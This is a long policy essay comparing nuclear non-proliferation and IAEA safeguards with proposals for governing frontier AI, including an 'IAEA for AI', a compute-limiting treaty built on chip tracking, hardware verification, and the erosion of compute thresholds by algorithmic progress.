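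Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this to the United Nations in June 1946, adding penalties that no country could veto. The Americans would give up their bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first, and the talks never settled which should happen first. Robichaud thinks the proposal had little chance in any case, since neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. Andrei Gromyko, who represented the Soviet Union in the talks, wrote decades later that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up the American ones. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, a few months after an American intelligence report had given 1950 as the earliest possible date.

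### The bargain of 1968

By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both saw more danger in new nuclear states than in a treaty, and they negotiated one together. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but promised not to help others get them. The other members promised not to acquire any and to accept safeguards, the IAEA's accounting and inspection measures for detecting diversion of nuclear material to weapons. In return, they would get help with civilian nuclear technology, and the five promised to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, though the treaty set no deadline.

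France and China at first declined to join, as did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, which marks a boundary but stops nobody. In 1974 India tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive, and the CIA soon listed ten more countries that might follow. Since then only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built nuclear weapons, and South Africa dismantled its six.

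Part of the explanation is that suppliers tightened their controls after the Indian test. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on a "trigger list" of items that no member would export without IAEA safeguards. The superpowers also restrained their allies. The United States offered protection to countries that gave up the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within the Warsaw Pact. Countries that cheated risked sanctions or military attack, as when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Robichaud gives even more weight to a norm that grew up around the treaty, so that most governments stopped seeing nuclear weapons as useful or respectable.

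The forecasts of the time are good evidence that politics mattered. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation to build a bomb once it was physically able to. If the material had been the only obstacle, proliferation should have followed the spread of reactors and enrichment plants, which the United States was encouraging through its Atoms for Peace programme. Instead, about two dozen countries now have much of what they would need to build a bomb but have not built one. The scarce material made a bomb slow and expensive to build, which gave other governments time to dissuade countries from building one.

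The regime did much less to limit the arsenals of countries that already had the bomb. At the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union together held about 57,000 nuclear weapons.

### Keeping account of plutonium

Under IAEA safeguards, a state without nuclear weapons first declares what nuclear material it has and where. It also gives the agency the design of each plant, so that inspectors know where material enters, is stored and leaves. The state must keep national accounts of its nuclear material, which the agency checks rather than compiling a separate set.

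Inspectors then measure. They count and weigh containers, read the radiation coming from them, and send small samples to a laboratory. From time to time the plant stops and takes stock, and the inspectors compare the result with the books:

MUF = B + R − S − E

B is the stock at the beginning of the period, R is what the plant received, S is what it shipped out, and E is the stock at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". It would be zero if every measurement were perfect and nobody had taken anything.

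Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again. If a container's seal is intact, the contents are presumably unchanged. Someone has to open the container and measure the contents if the seal is broken, although a broken seal doesn't prove theft. On their next visit, the inspectors check the seals, review the recordings and measure a random sample of items. If the figures don't add up and the state can't explain why, the IAEA's board can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, but the IAEA has no power to punish anyone itself.

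The system also needs a definition of how much missing material matters. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235), an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for manufacturing losses, and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, so a skilled designer could use less.

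The timeliness goals set how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion. The agency bases them on conversion time, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into bomb components. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that these estimates pessimistically assume the state already has the secret facilities it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested every non-nuclear part. The usual goal is one month for fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for natural and low-enriched uranium. The goals can be longer where the agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared material. Even the one-month goal is longer than the seven to ten days the agency estimates a prepared state would need to convert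 plutonium metal.

This system works less well at large plants. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant was designed to handle roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If a plant that size has a 1 percent uncertainty in its yearly balance, it cannot account for 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if everyone there is honest.

A short calculation shows how little the balance reveals. Suppose the 1 percent is a standard deviation, written σ, and the errors follow a normal curve. Inspectors don't want to accuse an honest operator every year, so they set the alarm at a level that an honest plant would exceed only one year in twenty. If a thief takes D kilograms, the chance that the alarm goes off is

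Φ(D/σ − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ at 80 kg, a theft of 8 kg has a 6 percent chance of setting off the alarm, against 5 percent if nobody steals anything. The thief would have to take about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, to face a 95 percent chance of discovery.

Taking stock every month helps, because the plant handles only about 670 kg of plutonium between balances, and 1 percent of that is less than 7 kg. But a thief can take a little each month and stay within the error. And if an instrument is wrong by the same fraction every time, the monthly errors still add up to 80 kg over the year. At plants of this size the agency therefore depends on cameras, constant monitoring of tanks and pipes, and inspectors who are present whenever the plant is running. Even for plutonium, which is about as controllable as a dangerous substance can be, accounting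 alone cannot rule out the theft of one bomb's worth from a large plant.

### What Iraq left out

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been working on enrichment in other buildings at the same centre and at secret sites elsewhere. The earlier inspectors had done their job, which was to check what Iraq had declared, and Iraq had not declared the programme. In the same decade the agency learned that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium.

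Nuclear material became easier to monitor partly because, in 1997, the agency approved a model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that states sign voluntarily. Under the protocol, a state also declares its uranium mines, its research on the fuel cycle, and its manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, often with a day's notice, and wipe surfaces with cloths that pick up microscopic particles. A laboratory can identify these traces years later, so inspectors can detect enrichment even in a building that looks like an ordinary factory. In 2003 such samples revealed highly enriched uranium in Iran, which had told the agency that it had not enriched any uranium.

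Robichaud counts 140 states where the protocol is in force. It is weaker for states with nuclear weapons. The version the UK government (2018) published covers uranium mines and concentration plants only if they produce for a country without nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's findings for China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States concerned "selected facilities" that those governments had volunteered. The findings for India, Israel and Pakistan concerned only the particular items under safeguards.

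The leading AI developers are in the United States and China. A faithful copy of the NPT would put those two countries in the lightly inspected group and send the inspectors everywhere else. To inspect American and Chinese laboratories, an AI agency would need powers that neither government has ever given the IAEA over its own nuclear weapons programme.

Inspectors also face limits where their mandate is strong. North Korea left the agency in 1994, and Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating* reports that in 2019 the IAEA's director general said the agency was struggling to keep up with inspections because of budget cuts and the growing accessibility of nuclear technology. The treaty allows national enrichment, so a patient government can come close to building a bomb without breaking the rules. Robichaud suspects that Iran might have succeeded if it had waited before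 working on a weapon. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says that American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's facilities and force it to bargain away its programme have so far been unsuccessful. The treaty's members also ended their 2026 review conference without agreeing on a final document.

### "Something like an IAEA"

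The best-known proposal for an AI counterpart is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023). In it, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, by which they meant future systems far more capable than any at the time. An international authority would oversee every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely models were deployed, and set security requirements. Companies would first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, individual countries would follow, and the authority would come last. Smaller projects would need no licences or audits. The authority would deal with existential risk and leave national governments to decide matters such as what an AI may say.

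The real IAEA has few of these powers. Its inspectors look for missing material and undeclared work, and the agency publishes safety standards that governments mostly adopt by choice. It does not license reactors or decide which countries may run them. A body that could hold back a finished product would be closer to the authority proposed in the Baruch Plan, or to a drug regulator with worldwide reach. An "IAEA for AI" may appeal to people partly because the agency is known for succeeding at a narrower job.

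Robichaud, who is sympathetic to learning from the nuclear record, sees a different problem. The IAEA can work because people agree on how to operate a reactor safely, what counts as an accident, and which activities bring a country closer to a bomb. AI had no such consensus when he wrote, soon after OpenAI's proposal. Separating military from peaceful uses would not create one, because many safety researchers worry just as much about civilian systems that pursue the wrong goals.

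Guterres and Hassabis have since supported an IAEA-like body, but the most prominent proposal of autumn 2026 starts with the companies themselves. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace of development. Ferguson (2026) reports in *AIpocalypse Now* that Amodei wants outside evaluators embedded in all the frontier companies, common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Embedded evaluators would resemble the inspectors who stay at large plutonium plants. They could begin work without a treaty, but would then reach only the companies and countries that let them in.

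### Too many uses

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn made the fullest case against the nuclear model in a June 2025 AI Frontiers essay. They argue that AI is far more general than nuclear technology, that it has no input governments can withhold, and that its strategic value rises gradually, whereas a bomb's arrives all at once.

They argue that AI is more general than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the technology's most important geopolitical use is the bomb. AI has uses in every sector, and most of them will be commercial or, within armed forces, non-weapon uses such as decision support. In 2025 they considered it uncertain whether AI could help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction. They add that more physics doctorates would also help a country get the bomb, but nobody regulates doctorates like weapons.

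OpenAI's threshold addresses part of this, because an agency that oversees only the largest projects would leave most uses of AI alone, just as the IAEA leaves hospital X-ray machines alone. The comparison with doctorates also works better for nuclear weapons than for other kinds. A physicist can't build a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or another fissile material, so governments can tolerate the spread of the knowledge. Biological weapons don't depend on a similarly scarce material, so help with the knowledge could matter more.

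But the threshold does not fully answer the objection, because the most capable models are also the general-purpose ones that companies sell. Most countries lose almost nothing by giving up bomb-grade uranium, which has few civilian uses, but a country that gave up the most capable AI would lose some benefit in most of its economy. Under the NPT's 1968 bargain, states renounced nuclear weapons and got help with civilian nuclear technology. An AI treaty could not offer the same bargain, because the military and civilian products are often the same.

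### Nothing to withhold

Horowitz and Kahn describe the non-proliferation regime as an export cartel. Its members supply countries that want nuclear energy and refuse those that want weapons, which works only while nobody can get the supplies elsewhere. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, but Horowitz and Kahn doubt that the two are similar enough for the same approach to work. A few companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States dominate chip production, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese firms have a strong incentive to catch up. Better algorithms also reduce the need for chips. And if open models that trail the frontier are good enough for business, crime and most military work, restricting frontier models will not prevent the uses that matter.

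Horowitz and Kahn make nuclear materials sound more naturally scarce than they are. They describe finite raw materials concentrated in a few places, but plutonium and enriched uranium are manufactured, and many countries have uranium ore. Suppliers could mainly withhold plants, equipment and expertise, which is a closer match for the chip industry. The nuclear cartel also leaked. The network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to several governments, yet the regime survived. Leaks and temporary monopolies therefore don't settle whether controlling the supply of chips could work, particularly since Horowitz and Kahn agree that export controls can buy time.

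The objection is harder to answer once a model exists. Copying a model's weights leaves the owner's stock unchanged, so inspectors using an accounting equation like the one for plutonium would find no shortfall. AI also has no counterpart to the significant quantity, which the agency has kept at 8 kg of plutonium for decades because plutonium's physical properties do not change. The computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, so a limit on computation would have to fall too, and inspections would have to cover more and more companies.

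So an agency would have to concentrate on the stage before the weights exist. The timeliness goals support the same conclusion, because they are based on conversion time, and a finished model needs hardly any.

### All or nothing

The third objection is that acquiring AI may not change a country's position the way acquiring a nuclear weapon does. Even an old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other governments treat its owner, which is why countries have gone to war over the prospect of one. Horowitz and Kahn think AI is more like engines or electricity, where having the technology matters less than how good it is and how well people use it. If so, there is no single step to prevent, and it is hard to say what non-proliferation would mean.

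The security that nuclear capability provides is somewhat a matter of degree. Countries such as Japan get some security from being able to build a bomb quickly, and the superpowers would have had little reason to build 57,000 weapons if the first had given them all the value. But going from no bombs to one still makes a large difference, and the significant quantity identifies the material needed for that step to within a few kilograms. No known property of present AI systems marks a comparable threshold.

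A defender of the analogy can reply that superintelligence would be as sharp a break as the first bomb if the first country or company to build it gained a lasting advantage over all the others. Horowitz and Kahn accept that this is possible, though they call superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven concept and add that less advanced AI would still have strategic value. The reply has some force against them because OpenAI's proposal was about superintelligence from the start and expressly excluded ordinary systems, so an argument about today's AI doesn't refute the proposal.

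Researchers disagree about whether there would be a threshold. According to Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance*, artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, is one more information technology that would add to the existing security landscape and probably spread as earlier ones did. This argument from precedent depends on the assumption that AI able to do research, including research on AI, will follow the same pattern as computers and telegraphs.

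Even if there is a threshold, an inspector would need to know where it is. Before the first bomb was detonated, physicists could estimate how much plutonium one needed, but nobody can yet say which training run would produce a superintelligence, so a limit would have to be either very cautious or a guess. States would also be harder to persuade. They accepted the NPT's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states partly because the nuclear states could deter one another and protect their allies. If one state gained a decisive and permanent lead in AI, the other powers would have no comparable protection, and, as Daley points out, the leader would have little reason to accept monitoring.

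Belief in a threshold can be dangerous even if it is wrong, because a government convinced that its rival is months from permanent supremacy might well prefer sabotage to inspections. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* warns that treating AI like a nuclear attack risks reviving the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the arms race's most dangerous dynamics. Panda and McKeon write that two fears dominate the AI debate, one of which is that an adversary will be the first to cross a key threshold. They advise people who design verification to avoid planning around the worst case.

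### Standards bodies, and rules at home

Horowitz and Kahn would start by updating the institutions that already govern the areas where people use AI, from bank loans to weapons testing. Their international models are bodies that coordinate the safe use of widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits. They also mention the law of the sea and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

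Governments can enforce common standards without a cartel, as they do in civil aviation. Through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), they agree on standards for aircraft, crews and airports, which they write into national law and enforce on their own airlines. ICAO audits how well each government does this. It can't ground an aircraft, but other governments can refuse entry to airlines from a country that falls short, and those airlines then lose money. This approach can apply to a general-purpose technology and doesn't depend on controlling a scarce material. An AI company that wanted to sell its models abroad would have a similar reason to meet a common standard.

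The ICAO model is less help with the dangers that made people think of the IAEA. ICAO's founding convention does not apply to military aircraft, and its auditors don't search for hidden airlines, because an airline has no reason to hide. A government that secretly trained a dangerous model would not want customers abroad, so it would lose nothing by failing an audit. Aviation rules also rest on long experience of why aircraft crash, while AI developers still lack agreed tests for many of the failures that worry them most. Unlike ICAO and the IAEA, the FDA is part of a national government, so it can decide whether each new drug may go on sale, which is more control than the IAEA has over any reactor.

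Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche, a scholar of international relations, also criticised the analogy in a *Foreign Affairs* essay in September 2026. In a podcast the next month, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), they argued that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons. They don't dismiss the nuclear record altogether, and Panda and McKeon consider verification one of the areas where it gives useful guidance.

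Each government may wait for the others to act. One country's rules do not control a laboratory in another, and the secrecy of the 1946 Act did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Norms might fill some of this gap. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* defends borrowing from arms control partly by arguing that the NPT helped to stigmatise nuclear weapons. But that stigma grew out of what people learned about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and nobody would want a norm about AI to come from a similar disaster.

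The way safeguards work nevertheless supports LaRoche and Panda on the order of events. The IAEA checks accounts that a government has already compiled from its own operators. OpenAI's plan follows the same order, starting with companies, then countries, and finally an international authority. If governments set up an AI agency before they had comparable records, its inspectors would have little to check except what the companies chose to report.

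## A treaty on training compute: chips in the place of uranium

A finished model costs almost nothing to copy, so an agreement to limit frontier AI would have to take effect before the model is trained. Training requires thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Supporters of a compute treaty want inspectors to track those chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium. Their proposal is the strongest attempt to defend nuclear arms control as a model for governing AI, because they accept that nobody can count software and propose to count hardware instead.

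### Why chips are easier to control than models

Few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors. TSMC needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and two or three firms dominate the market for the fast memory the chips also need. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues collected these figures for a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They conclude that this supply chain would be relatively easy to monitor and hard to rebuild in secret, although China has started to build its own.

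Large training runs are also hard to hide. The chips exchange data constantly, so developers normally put them close together, in buildings with heavy power lines and cooling equipment. Scher and colleagues measure clusters in H100s, a common Nvidia chip. They think intelligence services can easily find a data centre with 100,000 of them and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

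Much of the reasoning comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues published in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes the case for governing compute, which is that outsiders can detect it, governments can deny people access to it, and anyone can measure it in FLOP. Data, algorithms and finished models don't have all three properties. Sastry and colleagues also recognized the idea's limits. Chips give off no radiation for a border guard to detect, and each year developers can reach a given level of performance with less computing power, which is also cheaper and more scattered.

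A year earlier, Baker (2023) had asked in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* whether rivals could verify rules on large training runs. Baker reviewed the inspection systems for non-proliferation, missile limits and test bans, and found that the strongest system of each kind had no known major failures. Weaker early systems did fail, including the IAEA's in Iraq before 1991.

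Baker then compared the likely objections to inspecting AI chips with ones that nuclear negotiators had overcome. Governments might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear weapons. Baker roughly estimated that the direct cost of inspections would be no higher than what states accept for nuclear safeguards. Governments have no tradition of inspecting AI, but every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one.

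This optimism depends on engineers first developing secure, affordable ways to check what a chip has done without exposing its owner's data, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system that they could expand later. The engineering work includes most of what makes AI difficult to verify, so Baker's argument shows that the obstacles left after it are familiar, not that a treaty is within reach. The nuclear record may also look better than it was, because it can't include violations that nobody discovered.

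### A draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley want to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, because they don't expect developers to learn how to control it in time. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries. The two would be the first members of an Executive Council, each with a veto, and a technical body would coordinate inspections and keep records. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members, which would give other countries a reason to join. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, could accept inspections without being a party, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

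The duties depend on the size of a training run and of the cluster of chips:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for safe uses |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
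| Owning a cluster larger than 16 H100s | Allowed only at a declared site open to inspectors |

The limits on clusters and on training support each other. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with a cluster of that size could train small models freely, but a training run of the banned size would take impractically long.

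The ban would begin far below the current frontier. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above the limit in mid-2025. People could keep using these models but could not train new ones above the limit. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty, which made navies scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what the parties already have.

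The draft makes an important improvement on the NPT by putting the leading powers under inspection as well. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve each monitored run in writing. The ban covers both civilian and military models, although the exceptions would bring back some of the difficulty of telling them apart. If the technical body allowed a larger run for medicine or self-driving cars, someone would have to judge whether the model was really meant for that use.

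The agreement would also require developers to show the technical body all their training code and data before a monitored run, although inspectors could not take copies away. Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that governments would resist this, especially in data centres that also serve intelligence agencies or the armed forces. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information and that neither the US nor the Chinese government currently has the political will to sign. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the full treaty.

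### Keeping account of chips

Each country would have 120 days from the agreement's start to find its clusters of more than 16 H100s and bring them into declared sites. It would give the technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Companies could keep their chips but would need to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving them. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making chips.

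Chips are easier to count than plutonium is to measure. They are separate objects, so inspectors can count them exactly, whereas the plutonium measured at a large reprocessing plant never exactly matches the records. But a correct count of chips proves less, because a chip could be training a banned model without leaving its declared rack, while plutonium has to leave its declared container to be used in a bomb. Inspectors therefore also have to find out what the chips are being used for.

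### What hardware can prove so far

Ansari rated 20 proposed ways of monitoring and controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. Some are available now, such as inspecting data centres and metering their power. Meters can reveal heavy use, but not whether the work is AI training or a climate simulation. Software that analyses power, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the training.

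Engineers could soon check where a chip is. A server at a known location would send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

The tools that could replace intrusive inspections are much less mature. One is a meter on the chip that counts operations and could stop the chip at a set limit. H100s already have counters, but they are designed for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. Another is proof of training, in which the developer regularly saves the model's weights and a record of the data used. An inspector then repeats some of the steps to check that they produce the same weights. No version of proof of training is yet provably secure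 or practical for a frontier run. Chips can also do work in a protected area and sign a statement about it, but the versions Ansari reviewed could not cover a job spread across many chips.

A government physically holds its own chips and can try to alter them. Ansari doubts that even a well-equipped laboratory could alter thousands of chips one by one, and so thinks the chips only need to reveal tampering, as the seals on IAEA containers do. A flaw that a government hid in the design or at the factory would be more serious, because every chip from that production line would have it.

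Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become common. Governments can require chip makers to install them only while production is concentrated, and in Ansari's scenarios it stays concentrated until somewhere between 2032 and 2036. The mechanisms might therefore arrive just as governments lose the power to require them. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so secret projects may be further along.

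A treaty signed soon would have to rely mainly on inspectors and cameras inside the data centres. Under the MIRI draft, if inspectors and cameras could not rule out banned training, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. A rival can verify fairly easily that the chips are off, but the owner loses all the income they would have earned.

### A limit that loses its meaning

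An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses. In practice a training run might get 40 percent of that, or about 4 × 10^14 useful operations. The number of chips a run needs is

N = C / (r × t)

where C is the total FLOP, r is the useful FLOP per second from each chip, and t is the length of the run in seconds. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or about 32,000 chips for 90 days. At up to 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw around 22 megawatts. Intelligence services could probably find a site of that size.

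Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the factor is between 2 and 50. The estimate includes gains from better data and from training after the main run, and Ho calls the evidence for it "pretty shoddy". If a capability needs C of training compute today and the annual gain is g, it needs C/g² after two years. The table also includes the threefold gain that Scher and colleagues use.

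| Annual efficiency gain | FLOP needed after two years | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 2× | 2.5 × 10^25 | 8,000 |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 10× | 10^24 | 320 |
| 50× | 4 × 10^22 | 13 |

On Ho's central estimate, a model that needs 32,000 chips today would need 320 in two years. Those 320 chips would draw about as much power as a large supermarket, and the training run would be only just large enough for the draft to ban it. At the top of Ho's range, 13 chips would be enough, and their owner would not even have to declare the cluster.

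Other estimates vary greatly with what researchers measure. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the gain from algorithms alone at about 1.6 times a year, holding data and model size fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly developers can match a capability that already exists. That measure is more relevant to a treaty that tries to keep existing capabilities from spreading. It may exaggerate the risk from capabilities that don't exist yet, because developers who are catching up can learn from the outputs of stronger models. Estimates based on the falling price of a benchmark score would exaggerate it further. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains, those prices also reflect cheaper hardware, pricing decisions and extra training that makes a model cheaper to run.

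Some evidence favours thresholds. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs get larger. Ho reports that in the paper's experiments a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern continues, a treaty that stopped runs from growing would also slow the efficiency gains, and a small secret cluster would benefit least from new methods. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so conclusions about runs a hundred thousand times larger are extrapolations.

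Negotiators could lower the limit as methods improve, but they could not keep doing so for long. Scher and colleagues write that if methods improve threefold each year, the monitored cluster size would have to fall threefold each year too. A limit of 16 H100s would fall below two after two years. The draft lets the head of the technical body lower a limit at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. Without both approvals, the old limit returns and becomes weaker every month as methods improve.

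A threshold may also need to rise. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and Ansari cites a proposal to raise this to 10^26 because training runs have grown so much. A fixed threshold can't both single out the largest models and keep a dangerous capability out of reach for long, because the first purpose requires raising it as the frontier advances and the second requires lowering it as methods improve.

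For this reason, the draft also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or help developers evade monitoring. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could follow their work through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Nuclear secrecy is a partial precedent, but a promising idea about AI needs much less equipment than a new way to enrich uranium. Barnett (2026), who co-wrote the draft and supports its approach, adds in *The Closing Window* that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

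### Capabilities added after the main run

Developers also improve models through further training after the main run. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but did better on many tests. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI had concentrated on further training of a smaller model.

The draft's limit on further training would stop large projects of this kind but not small ones. Ansari cites research finding that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, that is less than 10^22, so developers would not have to report it. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. A ban on new large models would leave dozens of existing ones available for this.

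Reasoning models can also become more capable with more computation at inference, and the draft allows people to run existing models. Barnett thinks governments might have to monitor inference too if this made models dangerous. If the extra reasoning needed very many chips, it would have to happen in large data centres that inspectors already watched, so this gap in the draft may be smaller than it looks.

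The gap would be much larger if someone had already trained a dangerous model. Barnett estimates that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sixteen undeclared chips might be enough to run such a model. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, but that limit also makes the treaty so hard to accept.

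### Smuggled chips and scattered training

Chips are small and valuable, and no public record shows where many of them are. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading American suppliers about the final destination of AI servers. Ansari quotes an assessment that the diversion of chips in breach of American export controls is small overall. That may be good enough for export controls, which mainly aim to slow a rival down. It is less reassuring for a treaty because, as Barnett notes, the absolute number of untracked chips is what matters.

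In the worked example, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs 32,000 chips, which would cost about $1 billion at 2025 prices. Smugglers would struggle to move so many unnoticed. On Ho's central estimate, two years of progress would cut the requirement to 320 chips, costing about $10 million. *Trends in AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Untracked chips will therefore probably become a smaller share of the world's supply, but there could still be enough of them for a secret run.

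A developer could also divide a training run among many small clusters in different places. This used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data so often, but newer methods need much less communication. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and in one project the sites exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. Ansari is unsure whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. If they could, a developer could split 320 chips into 20 clusters of 16, none of which would look large enough to declare.

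The draft would still forbid this, because it treats chips that work together as a single cluster, but inspectors would have to discover that the chips were connected. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of undeclared clusters, lowering the permitted cluster size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each measure would extend monitoring to more people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

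### Monitoring, espionage and doubt

Daley studies a much milder agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Each could still train whatever it liked, but would have some warning of what the other was doing. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and data-centre operators to keep records that reveal tampering. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and could request managed access, which is inspection under rules that let the inspected party protect unrelated secrets.

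Even these limited reports would reveal more than whether a country is complying. A series of them could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and purchases to estimate when the next model is due. It could also store the data and analyse it again years later with better AI.

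Such leaks drive Daley's loop, in which one side withholds data and the other demands more access. Domestic politics can speed up the loop, because the politicians and officials who must approve the agreement can use any remaining doubt to demand stricter proof. Better algorithms add to the doubt, since opponents can always ask whether the agreed threshold for the size of training runs still covers the models that matter.

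Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means designing the monitoring to separate evidence of compliance from everything else and letting the inspected side check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that filterability would work across a whole agreement against a determined state.

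He also proposes testing whether the doubts are justified. Experts would agree in advance on how someone might cheat, disclose who funds them, repeat one another's tests and publish the range of uncertainty. A panel that both governments trust would handle methods too sensitive to publish. Opponents who claimed that evasion was easy would then have to address the test results. Laboratories, chip makers and government agencies could start joint trials before negotiators took fixed positions, and repeat them in short cycles as the technology changed. The agreement would also need quick inspections and penalties settled in advance, such as loss of market access, so that governments could act before a forbidden training run was finished.

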